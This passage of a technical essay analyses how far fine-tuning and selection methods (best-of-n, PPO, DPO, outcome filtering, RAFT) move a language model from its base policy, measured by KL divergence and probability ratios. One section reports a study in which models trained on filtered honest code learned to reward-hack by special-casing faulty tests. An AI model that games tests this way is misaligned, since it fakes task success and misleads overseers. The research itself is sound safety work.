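The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. RL initially needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. RL could therefore have reached better true quality under a generous KL cap, while best-of-n would have done better under a tight one. The experiment used GPT-3 models with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might show other trends. The numbers date from 2022, and the experiment remains useful mainly for showing that two methods can gain score at very different rates as divergence increases.

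Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, as the derivation of the tilt would suggest, but didn't measurably change the gold score. Penalizing the model therefore had the same effect on true quality as stopping an unpenalized run earlier. They add that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty can keep training within the budget but doesn't improve the quality achieved with that budget.

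### Where the extra divergence went

Ideal KL-penalized fine-tuning produces the tilt, and no policy with the same divergence has a higher average proxy score. Best-of-n should therefore never score higher than ideal fine-tuning at the same divergence. It scored much higher than PPO, so PPO's extra divergence must come from the way training moves the model.

Gao and colleagues start by noting that best-of-n always samples from the original base policy, while each RL step starts from the policy that the last step produced. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. In RL without a penalty, they found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Steady movement in one direction would produce this pattern, because for small changes KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance moved. If 100 steps produced a divergence of 1 nat, 200 steps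 would produce about 4 nats and 1,000 steps about 100.

Quadratic growth explains how a long run can use up a large budget, but it can't fully explain the gap. Gao and colleagues also report that the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to √KL under both methods, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence. RL used more divergence because it gained less score per unit of √KL.

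Movement unrelated to the score would make fine-tuning use more divergence than sampling for the same gain. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that raise its KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. Suppose training moves the policy at an angle of 60 degrees to the direction that raises the score fastest. Only half of the distance contributes to raising the score, so the policy has to move twice as far for the same gain, which quadruples the divergence.

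Fine-tuning a language model can cause such movement at every token of every answer because it changes the model's weights, whereas best-of-n returns text exactly as the base model wrote it. If training adds an average of 0.02 nats of divergence per token, a 300-token answer accumulates 6 nats, about as much as best-of-1,000, even if none of the new wording is better. This explanation fits Gao and colleagues' results, but they don't prove it because the study did not measure how much of the RL divergence was of this kind.

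They found that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method, but they advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They also warn that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially at very little divergence. A single cap in nats can therefore suit one method and be badly wrong for another. A cap set where RL's quality peaks could let best-of-n go far past its own peak, while a cap set for best-of-n could stop RL before it had achieved much.

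### Training directly on preferences

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which inverts the formula for the tilt. If the fine-tuned model is the tilt for some score, then that score is β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Training can then adjust the model directly until these implied scores agree with people's choices between pairs of answers.

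In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization occurs without a separate reward model, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β to produce different amounts of divergence. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

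For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. In runs with looser KL constraints, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of the training data, and quality then declined as divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest from its base and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent overoptimization.

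The 2022 RL formula fitted these results well, with win rate in place of the gold score. But a best-of-n type of curve fitted about equally well, so we can't conclude from the data that direct methods follow the RL pattern in particular.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a training objective that depends only on the answers in the preference pairs, which are a tiny share of all possible answers. In the router example, suppose that people compared only brief answers with complete ones. Policy A, described earlier, gave the brief, complete and padded answers probabilities of 0.25, 0.72 and 0.03. A second policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.144 and 0.806 has the same ratio of complete to brief answers, so both policies get the same score under DPO's objective. But the second policy gives the harmful padded answer four times out of five, and its KL divergence from the base is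 2.69 nats, compared with 0.13 for Policy A. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the training data.

### More recent measurements of RL's movement

Since 2025, several groups have measured how far RL moves a language model from its starting point, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their results are much more favorable to RL, but they compare it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, rather than with best-of-n.

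In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, comparing RL without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL had moved the model much less and done less damage to its other abilities. To find the cause, they tested an RL variant that learns only from the model's own correct answers. It stayed about as close to the base model as ordinary RL did, while a method that learned from both good and bad answers supplied in advance moved much further. They conclude that RL stays close because the model learns from samples of its own current behaviour.

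Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under idealized conditions, RL ends at the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base. This policy is the base restricted to its correct answers, and its divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the base's chance of being right. If the base solves a problem 30% of the time, the divergence is 1.2 nats, and if it solves the problem 1% of the time, the divergence is 4.6 nats. The policy is the same as a quantilizer with q = p. They caution that real neural networks do not generally meet the theorem's conditions.

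The contrast with 2022 comes partly from the reward. Once a model always answers correctly, a right-or-wrong reward stops pushing it to change. A learned score has no such stopping point, because some other answer may always score slightly higher. The proof therefore guarantees nothing about RL against a reward model.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a number puzzle. The table gives their estimates of KL divergence from the starting model. For RL, they used GRPO with a penalty strength of 0.05. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

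| Starting model and training | Instructions | Knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, RL | 2.6 | 4.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, imitating its own correct answers | 52.4 | 39.3 | 796.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, imitating a larger model | 61.1 | 48.4 | 1,254.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, RL | 1.5 | 0.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, imitating its own correct answers | 25.0 | 3.0 | 896.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, imitating a larger model | 47.8 | 9.2 | 846.6 |

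RL diverged least in every column, but its largest divergence was more than a hundred times its smallest. A designer therefore can't assume that RL's divergence will be small on a new task without measuring it.

These figures are not comparable with those from 2022, because Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both average the log ratio over the starting model's outputs, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged it over the new policy's. For best-of-64 without ties, the divergence is 3.17 nats when averaged over the new policy's outputs, as in the departure budget, and n − 1 − ln n, or 58.8 nats, when averaged over the starting model's.

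The second and fifth rows of the table support the idea that training can move a model for reasons unrelated to reward. The models learned from correct answers they had written before training, so the material was about as close to the base policy as possible. Nothing in those answers required the models to get worse at other tasks, but when the Llama model learned the knowledge task this way, its accuracy on other tasks fell by an average of 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 points under RL.

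The explicit penalty again mattered less than its place in the objective suggests. Chen and colleagues repeated the RL runs without it (β = 0) and mostly found the same balance between learning the new task and keeping old abilities, except with the Llama models on instruction following. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute this balance to the use of the model's own fresh samples.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model with RL-trained versions of it, token by token, on competition mathematics to see where in an answer they diverged. A version trained without a KL penalty showed almost no difference from the base model at over 83% of token positions, and a more tightly constrained version showed almost none at over 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. RL mostly shifted probability among words that were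 already likely under the base model, and the average change was largest near the start of an answer.

These few changes account for the gain in accuracy. Inserting a small fraction of tokens from the RL model as the base model wrote a solution raised accuracy towards the RL model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

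Sparse changes can still add up to a large divergence. In a 2,000-token solution, 17% of positions is 340 tokens. At an average of 0.05 nats each, those tokens would total 17 nats, more than best-of-60,000 uses.

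## Filtering demonstrations by outcome

Outcome filtering uses the departure budget before training starts. For example, a help desk can train its model only on calls after which the customer's router worked.

The training step is imitation, with no reward model or penalty. The trained model still differs from the base policy, which here is the model that training on every demonstration would have produced.

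### How far a filter moves the policy

Suppose the filter keeps the best outputs, which together make up a fraction f of the base policy's probability. A model that imitates them perfectly gives each kept output the probability π₀(y)/f and gives all others zero. Every output the new model can produce has therefore become exactly 1/f times as likely. The log ratio is the same for all of them, so its average equals its maximum:

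KL = ln(1/f) = ln(maximum ratio)

Keeping the best tenth of demonstrations gives a maximum ratio of 10 and a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. Keeping the best hundredth raises these to 100 and 4.61 nats. The resulting policy is a quantilizer with q = f, where f is the fraction kept. Its KL divergence is the largest possible for its maximum ratio.

The formula becomes an upper bound if the filter keeps some copies of an output and drops others. If k(y) is the chance that a demonstration of y survives, the new probability is π₀(y) · k(y)/f. Since k(y) is at most 1, the new probability is at most 1/f times the original. In the router example, the cutoff for q = 0.1 fell among identical complete answers, so the KL divergence was 0.87 nats instead of 2.30.

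All of this assumes perfect imitation. In practice, training can also change behaviour that the filter did not affect, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so a designer still has to measure the trained model's departure.

### Weighting demonstrations by reward

A filter gives each demonstration a weight of one or zero. Reward-weighted imitation uses the reward as the weight, so a demonstration with a reward of 3 counts three times as much as one with a reward of 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this trains the model to match the original data distribution multiplied by the reward and rescaled, with negative rewards counted as zero. The maximum ratio of a demonstration's new probability to its original probability is the highest reward divided by the average reward.

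Weighting the three router answers by their proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.04. The maximum ratio is 1.97, the KL divergence is 0.06 nats, and true quality rises from 1.74 to 1.83. A filter with f = 0.5 has nearly the same maximum ratio, but its KL divergence is 0.69 nats and true quality rises to 2.48.

The weights also depend on where the scoring scale starts. Adding ten points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but cut the maximum ratio to 1.13. A filter that keeps a fixed fraction of the demonstrations would still keep the same ones.

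### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

A model can generate its own demonstrations. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a popular and simple baseline, used for Meta's Llama 2 Chat models among others, but notes that it has no standard implementation. Successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

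*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats this process in rounds. In each round, the current model generates K answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer for each, and the current model trains on those answers. One round teaches the model to imitate best-of-K. If the imitation is perfect, no answer becomes more than K times as likely as it was before the round.

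The limit grows quickly over several rounds. Picking the best of 8 answers from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-8 gives best-of-64. With K = 8, RAFT took 15 to 18 rounds to converge, and 15 perfect rounds would allow a maximum ratio of 8¹⁵, or about 35 trillion. The acceptance rate in one round is therefore a poor guide to how far the finished model may have moved.

In practice, imitation fell well short of this ideal. Dong and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human-preferred replies, with an average proxy score of 0.77. The best of 32 samples from that model averaged 3.43. After RAFT with K = 32, single samples averaged only 2.29, compared with 2.08 for the best PPO model in their main comparison. On 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT's reply 66 times and that PPO model's 14 times. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, the margin was only 44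 to 32. RAFT also had an advantage because it updated the whole model, while memory limits restricted PPO to training a small set of added weights.

RAFT can include a KL penalty by subtracting a multiple of each answer's log ratio from its score before ranking. With K = 8, the strongest penalty tested kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the average score from 2.14 to 2.03. Dong and colleagues observe that the first rounds of fine-tuning change the model considerably, so PPO may do better when the designer wants only a slight change. *Agent Q* (2024) points out that without an explicit penalty, only the number of training rounds limits the divergence.

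Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) follows a similar pattern, with one step that grows the dataset with the model's own samples and a separate step that improves the model on that dataset (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST by scoring each answer to a mathematics or programming problem as right or wrong. It derives the method from expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between weighting outputs by their chance of earning a high reward and fitting the model to the weighted outputs.

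### Imitation as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection to RL explicit. Give every output that passes the filter a reward of 1 and every other output 0. RL would maximize the success rate, which is the base policy's average of x times the reward, where x is the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Because x is never less than 1 + ln x,

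success rate ≥ f · (1 + average of ln x over the kept outputs)

Imitation training raises the average log-probability of the kept outputs, which raises a lower bound on the quantity that RL maximizes.

At the start of training, x is 1 everywhere and the bound equals the true success rate, f. The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the output alone determines success, perfect imitation succeeds every time, but the bound reaches only 0.85 when f is 0.5 and 0.056 when f is 0.01.

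A loose bound does no harm there, because the policy that maximizes it also has the highest possible success rate. This changes if the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers: the left wins half the time and the right always wins. A demonstrator who pulls each equally often wins three-quarters of the time. The winning runs contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so an imitator pulls right two-thirds of the time and wins five-sixths of the time. Always pulling right would win every time, but the filter has removed the failures that show the left lever sometimes loses.

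Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance weighting, gives a kept example more weight as the model being trained assigns it more probability. In the lever game, the model then learns to pull right every time. This doubles the probability of pulling right, whereas the filter alone could raise it by a factor of at most 4/3. The value of f alone therefore no longer limits the departure. Qin and Springenberg also limit the weights to keep training stable.

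A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with this method on 1,000 worked solutions, chosen from a much larger pool, scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored 56.7%. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the difference is three questions. On MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the gain was only 0.4 points. A different model had written the solutions, so ln(1/f) would not measure how far the fine-tuned model had moved from its starting point. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* analyses another way of reweighting examples and also finds a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning provides, but reports that this reweighting is unstable on some tasks.

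Plain filtering can still raise scores substantially. Qin and Springenberg list benchmark results for simulated robots that learned from recordings of mixed quality. Imitating only the best tenth of the recordings raised the score from 18.1 to 75.9 for a hopping robot and from 26.0 to 62.5 for a walking one, but only from 36.6 to 40.6 for a third robot, the half-cheetah.

### Lucky successes

These robot tasks involve little chance, so repeating a successful sequence of actions usually works again. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argue that such benchmarks hide a weakness of learning from successful runs. They study return-conditioned learning, which trains a model to predict actions from the situation and the total reward the run eventually earned. The user then asks the model for a high reward. Asking for a reward of 1 amounts to imitating the recorded runs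 that earned 1.

In one gambling example, one action always earns 1. Another sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded runs that earned 1, a third took the gamble. A policy that imitates those runs perfectly also gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, even though every run it learned from earned 1. More data wouldn't help, because the filter removes the losing gambles however large the dataset is.

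The gambler's luck comes after the action, so it makes a bad action look good but doesn't break the 1/f limit. Luck that the model can see before it acts is worse for a departure budget.

For example, suppose a help desk keeps only the records of calls where the router worked an hour later. In 1 call out of 100, the problem is an outage that is about to end, so the call succeeds whatever the agent does. Every other call succeeds only if the agent remotely erases the router's settings, which human agents do once in a million calls.

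Out of 100 million calls, the filter keeps the million outage calls and 99 others. In all 99, the agent erased the settings. A model whose input shows whether there is an outage, and which imitates the kept calls perfectly, will erase the settings whenever there isn't one, which is 99% of the calls it will receive.

| | Outage visible before acting | Outage not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls kept | 1.0001% | 1.0001% |
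| Limit suggested by 1/f | 100 | 100 |
| Erasures among kept calls | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Erasures by the perfect imitator | 99% | 0.01% |
| Actual maximum ratio | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Actual KL (nats) | 13.7 | 0.0004 |

The kept data is identical in both columns. It differs from the full data by a factor of only 100, and almost all of that difference is in how common outages are. They make up 1% of all calls and 99.99% of the kept ones. The model can't cause outages, so they still make up only 1% of the real calls it answers, and the outcome that came from luck in the records comes from the rare action instead.

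A real model would probably not learn such a sharp rule from 99 calls among a million. It would carry over some ordinary behaviour from the outage calls. But this protection comes from imperfect learning, so it weakens as the model gets better at imitating the data.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a result only if selecting runs with that result leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged at every step. Under the same condition, the imitator's runs have the same distribution as the kept runs, so the 1/f limit on its departure holds. The help desk's records don't meet the condition because outages are far more common among successful calls than among all calls.

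The ESPER method groups runs so that a run's group is independent of chance events, then labels each run with its group's average reward. On a scale where the best possible policy averages 1, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, compared with −0.02 for ordinary return-conditioning. It scored 0.99 compared with 0.80 at Connect Four against a randomized opponent, and 0.81 compared with 0.57 at the puzzle game 2048.

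### Easy prompts as a form of luck

Prompts can have the same effect as the outage, because the model sees the prompt before answering and some prompts are much easier than others. Suppose a base model answers half of its prompts correctly 99% of the time and the other half only 0.1% of the time, and a filter keeps every correct answer and discards the rest. On a hard prompt, a perfect imitator of the kept answers makes correct answers 1,000 times as likely, even though the filter keeps nearly half of all answers, which suggests a maximum ratio of about 2.

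Giving hard prompts the most weight in training is desirable if the kept answers are correct. But if the checker also passes one in a thousand wrong answers, about half of the kept answers are wrong on prompts that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts. Training then gives the most weight to the prompts whose labels are least reliable.

Ranking answers separately for each prompt, as RAFT does, avoids the problem. Lambert compares two ways of choosing five training examples from five prompts with four answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt uses every prompt once and limits the maximum ratio to 4 for each. Taking the five highest scores overall uses two answers to one prompt and none to another, and doesn't limit the ratio for individual prompts. The help desk could likewise keep the best 1% of outage calls and the best 1% of other calls, so that erasures would become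 at most 100 times as common.

Grouping demonstrations is harder when chance can affect a long task at any point. Two software projects may start from the same instructions and then have different server failures. A fair comparison would need actions taken after the same failure, but the records may contain only one example of each failure.

### Traits that pass through the filter

A filter checks a demonstration's outcome, but the model imitates the whole demonstration. Filtering leaves habits unrelated to the outcome as common as before, and it can make a habit that helps to pass the filter up to 1/f times as common, where f is the fraction of demonstrations kept.

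Developers sometimes add such a preference deliberately. In *BrowserAgent*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions by operating a web browser. They sampled four answers to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they used the right answer with the most reasoning steps as the demonstration, on the theory that more steps indicate deeper thinking.

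The unwanted trait can also come from the source of the data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, but the model could pass it by writing a special case for that input. This is an example of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored.

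They generated solutions with an instruction that encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model as a judge to remove any remaining hacks. They then removed by hand two or three that the judge had missed. The final dataset contained 146 honest solutions.

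When one copy of the model was trained on these solutions with the original instruction attached, its hacking rate fell. When another copy was trained on the same solutions without the instruction, its hacking rate rose significantly on new problems of the same type, even though none of the solutions contained a hack.

The likely cause is the reasoning written before each program. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Some considered a special case but were followed by an honest program. Training without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, and on new problems this more often ended in a hack.

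Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues have studied, where a trait passes from one model to another through training data, even when the data look unrelated to the trait. Azarbal and colleagues reasoned that such an effect should not carry over to a different base model, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often from the start, but it fell less than it did with the instruction attached. The effect therefore can't be purely subliminal, though subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

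The experiment covers one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would show more directly where the trait came from, but Azarbal and colleagues did not do this. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

The filter's ratio is relative to the policy that produced the data. Removing hacks from a source that hacks 28% of the time makes each honest solution at most about 1.4 times as likely as it was in that source. But the source was the model with the encouraging instruction, and the departure budget is measured from the model without it, so the ratio leaves out the difference between the two. Azarbal has since described a method that swaps the instructions the other way, generating answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour and then training on them with more permissive instructions.

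### Filtering by topic

Developers also filter training data by topic, for example by removing documents about dangerous pathogens. A topic filter removes good documents along with bad ones, because its purpose is to keep the model from learning the subject at all. An outcome filter keeps the subject and changes which approach the model learns. Topic filtering doesn't select for high scores, so it doesn't favour outputs that a faulty reward model overrates.

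The divergence formula also applies to topic filters, but it poorly reflects their effect. Removing 1% of the data makes everything else only about 1.01 times as likely, and the KL divergence is only 0.01 nats, yet a perfect imitator would never produce anything like the removed documents. Both measures in the departure budget are designed to detect outputs that become more likely, whereas a topic filter works by removing some outputs entirely.

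The formula also can't predict how the model will answer a question about the missing topic, because the kept data contains no examples to imitate. A real model will generalize from related material, and later fine-tuning may teach it some of what the filter removed.

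## Adding up departures across stages and holding them under one cap

A help desk might filter its transcripts, fine-tune the resulting model against a reward model, and then return the best of eight answers to each question. Each stage has its own departure, but the designer's cap applies to the finished system. Limits on the maximum ratio multiply across stages, but KL divergences don't combine as simply, and adding them can understate the total.

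### Multiplying the ratios

Call the base policy π₀, the trained model π₁, and the finished system, which selects among the trained model's outputs, π₂. For any output y,

π₂(y)/π₀(y) = π₂(y)/π₁(y) · π₁(y)/π₀(y)

Neither factor on the right can exceed the maximum ratio of its own stage, so the maximum ratio of the whole system is at most the product of the two stages' maximum ratios. If training makes each output at most 4 times as likely as under the base model, and best-of-8 makes each output at most 8 times as likely as under the trained model, then the finished system makes each output at most 32 times as likely as under the base model. The same bound holds for any number of stages in any order, even if they use different scores.

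The combined ratio reaches the product only if every stage gives its largest boost to the same output. Suppose a developer distils best-of-2 into the weights with a scorer that always prefers the longer answer, and the system then draws two answers and returns the shorter one. The rule allows a ratio of 4. Without ties, an answer with length rank t, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, becomes 4t(1 − t²) times as likely. This is at most 1.54 because the second stage mostly undoes the first.

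### Pricing the first stage on the final outputs

Now suppose both stages use the same score. The developer distils best-of-8 into the weights perfectly, so one sample from the trained model has the same distribution as the best of eight from the base. At inference, the system draws eight samples from the trained model and returns the best. One sample ranks below t with probability t⁸, so all eight do with probability (t⁸)⁸ = t⁶⁴, which makes the finished system equivalent to best-of-64 from the base. The result also holds when the model can repeat an answer, because Beirami and colleagues' exact formula for best-of-n uses the same powers.

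As expected, the two maximum ratios of 8 multiply to 64. Each stage alone has a KL divergence of 1.20 nats, by the formula for best-of-n without ties. These add up to 2.41 nats, but best-of-64 has a divergence of 3.17 nats. A designer with a cap of 3 nats who added the two figures would wrongly conclude that the system was within budget.

The missing 0.77 nats come from the way KL divergence averages. Taking logarithms of the ratio equation and averaging over the finished system's outputs gives

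KL(π₂, π₀) = KL(π₂, π₁) + average of ln(π₁(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs of π₂

The last term averages the first stage's log ratio over the finished system's outputs, while the 1.20 nats is the average over the trained model's outputs before selection. Selection favours outputs that training had already made much more likely, so the last term is larger than 1.20 nats.

At rank t, the first stage's log ratio is ln 8 + 7·ln t. The average of ln t is −1/8 for best-of-8 and −1/64 for best-of-64. The log ratio therefore averages 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats over the first stage's outputs but 2.08 − 0.109 = 1.97 nats over the final outputs. Adding the second stage's 1.20 nats to the 1.97 gives the correct total of 3.17.

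For best-of-m followed by best-of-n, subtracting the two separate formulas from the formula for best-of-mn leaves

1 + 1/(mn) − 1/m − 1/n = (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n)

With m = n = 8, this is 49/64, or about 0.77 nats. It is always less than one nat, so the error stays modest for two stages of this kind.

For other pairs of stages, the sum can be much less accurate. Suppose human agents erase a router's settings once in a million calls, and fine-tuning raises this to once in a thousand. If little else changes, the fine-tuning has a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. A selection rule that always picks the erasure when it can then adds ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. The two figures add up to about 6.91 nats, but the finished system erases settings on every call, so its true divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.82 nats. Measured on the final outputs, the fine-tuning contributes 6.91 nats, more than a thousand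 times its divergence when measured alone.

Adding the stages' departures can also overstate the total. In the example where the second stage favoured short answers, each stage's departure is 0.19 nats on its own, and the two sum to 0.39, but the finished system is only 0.14 nats from the base.

Divergences add exactly in one common case, when training perfectly imitates a filter's best quarter. Every remaining output then has the same log ratio, ln 4, whichever outputs a later stage favours, so applying best-of-8 afterwards gives a total divergence of 1.39 + 1.20 = 2.59 nats. If the developer instead distils best-of-8 first and the system then returns a random answer from the trained model's top quarter, the divergence is 3.35 nats, although the maximum ratio is 32 in both cases.

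A designer who knows only that fine-tuning used K nats can still get a guaranteed limit for fine-tuning followed by best-of-n. Selection makes no output more than n times as likely as under the fine-tuned model, so the positive log ratios from fine-tuning can contribute at most n times as much to the average as before. Negative log ratios can have offset at most 1/e, or about 0.37 nats, of that contribution in the original figure. The total is therefore at most

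ln n − (n − 1)/n + n·(K + 0.37)

For K = 1.20 and n = 8, this gives 13.8 nats, more than four times the true value in the 8-by-8 example. The limit is valid but too loose to help much in setting n.

### Repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues considered repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a new reward model trained on fresh human feedback. To predict the result, they assumed that the square root of KL divergence adds up over rounds, as the quadratic growth of KL in their RL runs suggested.

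For two rounds of 1.20 nats, the assumption gives (1.097 + 1.097)² = 4.82 nats. The table compares this assumption with plain addition and the true value for repeated, perfectly distilled best-of-8 using the same score throughout. All KL figures are in nats and assume no ties.

| Rounds | Maximum ratio | KL by plain addition | True KL | KL if square roots add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
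| 2 | 64 | 2.41 | 3.17 | 4.82 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4.82 | 7.32 | 19.3 |
| 15 | 35 trillion | 18.1 | 30.2 | 271 |

Fifteen rounds is realistic, since RAFT took at least that many with this batch size. At fifteen rounds, plain addition underestimates the true value by 12 nats, while the square-root rule gives nine times that value.

The square-root rule works for small, steady shifts in one direction. For example, the exponential tilt of the three router answers with a penalty strength of 2 has a divergence of 0.037 nats. Applying the same tilt again is equivalent to tilting once with a strength of 1, which has a divergence of 0.150 nats. The square-root rule correctly predicts this value, whereas plain addition gives 0.075. The rule fails for repeated best-of-8 because each round is a large jump, and the divergence then grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Neither rule is safe without knowing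 how the stages move the policy.

Gao and colleagues used the assumption to predict how much repeated rounds would improve quality. Their RL curve gives a gold score of d·(a − b·ln d) at a distance d = √KL. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same in every round, the scores add up to

d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Using k rounds therefore gains b·d·ln k over a single run of the same total length. The policy is optimized only briefly against each reward model, so it has less opportunity to exploit that model's errors. Going from 1 round to 4 adds 1.39·b·d, and going from 4 to 16 adds the same amount. More rounds don't recover any loss that the constant a captures, such as the effect of random noise in the proxy score.

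Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. They point out that it can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the RL curve should break down at very short distances. The prediction also depends on replacing the reward model. In the 8-by-8 example, both stages use the same score, so the second stage exploits the same errors as the first, and the result overoptimizes exactly as much as best-of-64.

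The prediction can also lead a designer to use more KL divergence. In the formula, the distance at which the gold score peaks is proportional to the number of rounds, k, so four rounds that each stop at their own peak would give four times the gain of one such round but use sixteen times the KL divergence. A fixed cap allows only the smaller gain of b·d·ln k.

### Growth over the steps of a task

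Departures also accumulate within a single task. Suppose an automated help-desk agent takes 20 actions to resolve a call. At each step, the system draws two possible actions from the base policy and takes the one that scores higher, which can at most double an action's probability. The probability of each response from the customer's router doesn't depend on which policy chose the action, so it cancels out of the ratio between a sequence's probabilities under the two policies. A complete sequence of 20 actions can therefore become up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as likely as under the base policy.

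The system has drawn only 40 actions, which takes about as much work as generating two complete sequences. Choosing between two complete sequences would have limited the ratio to 2.

Language models can use the same method by generating an answer in blocks and keeping the best of n candidates for each block before continuing. This requires a score for unfinished answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the whole answer is at most the average number of blocks times the single-stage formula for best-of-n. For 20 blocks with n = 2, the bound is 20 × 0.193 = 3.86 nats. They report that selecting by block generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and divergence to selecting among whole answers, with n one-tenth as large.

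KL figures can be added across blocks here because each block's candidates come straight from the base policy and the average is taken over the text that the system actually produces. But the total again doesn't show how much the probabilities of rare sequences can change. An average log ratio of 3.86 corresponds to a typical factor of about 48, while the probability of a sequence that was the unlikely winner at every step can rise by a factor of a million.

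A designer who wants to limit the ratio for the whole task to 64 can use best-of-2 at only 6 of the 20 steps. Spreading the allowance evenly would limit each step to a factor of 1.23, which requires a weaker selection rule than best-of-2.

### Known and estimated departures

All these calculations need a figure for each stage, and a designer can trust some of these figures more than others. For best-of-n, the number n fixes the maximum ratio and an upper limit on the KL divergence before anyone runs the system. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper limit to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give rare large ratios more weight as a setting α rises. At α = 1 the measure is KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the maximum ratio. For best-of-64 without ties, the divergence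 is 3.17 nats at α = 1, 3.47 at α = 2, and 4.16 (ln 64) in the limit.

For some selection rules, the designer has to estimate the departure from the runs themselves. In rewind-and-repeat, the system keeps drawing until an output's score reaches a set threshold. If a fraction w of base outputs would pass, the KL divergence is ln(1/w), as for an outcome filter. The designer may not know w, but Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence from the number of draws alone, without the models' probabilities. If the system stopped at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draw passed. The expected value of this estimate is exactly the KL divergence.

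For a trained network, the designer has to estimate the KL divergence by averaging log ratios over sampled answers. An output that appears once in a million samples hardly affects this average, so a few thousand samples can give a useful estimate for the prompts tested.

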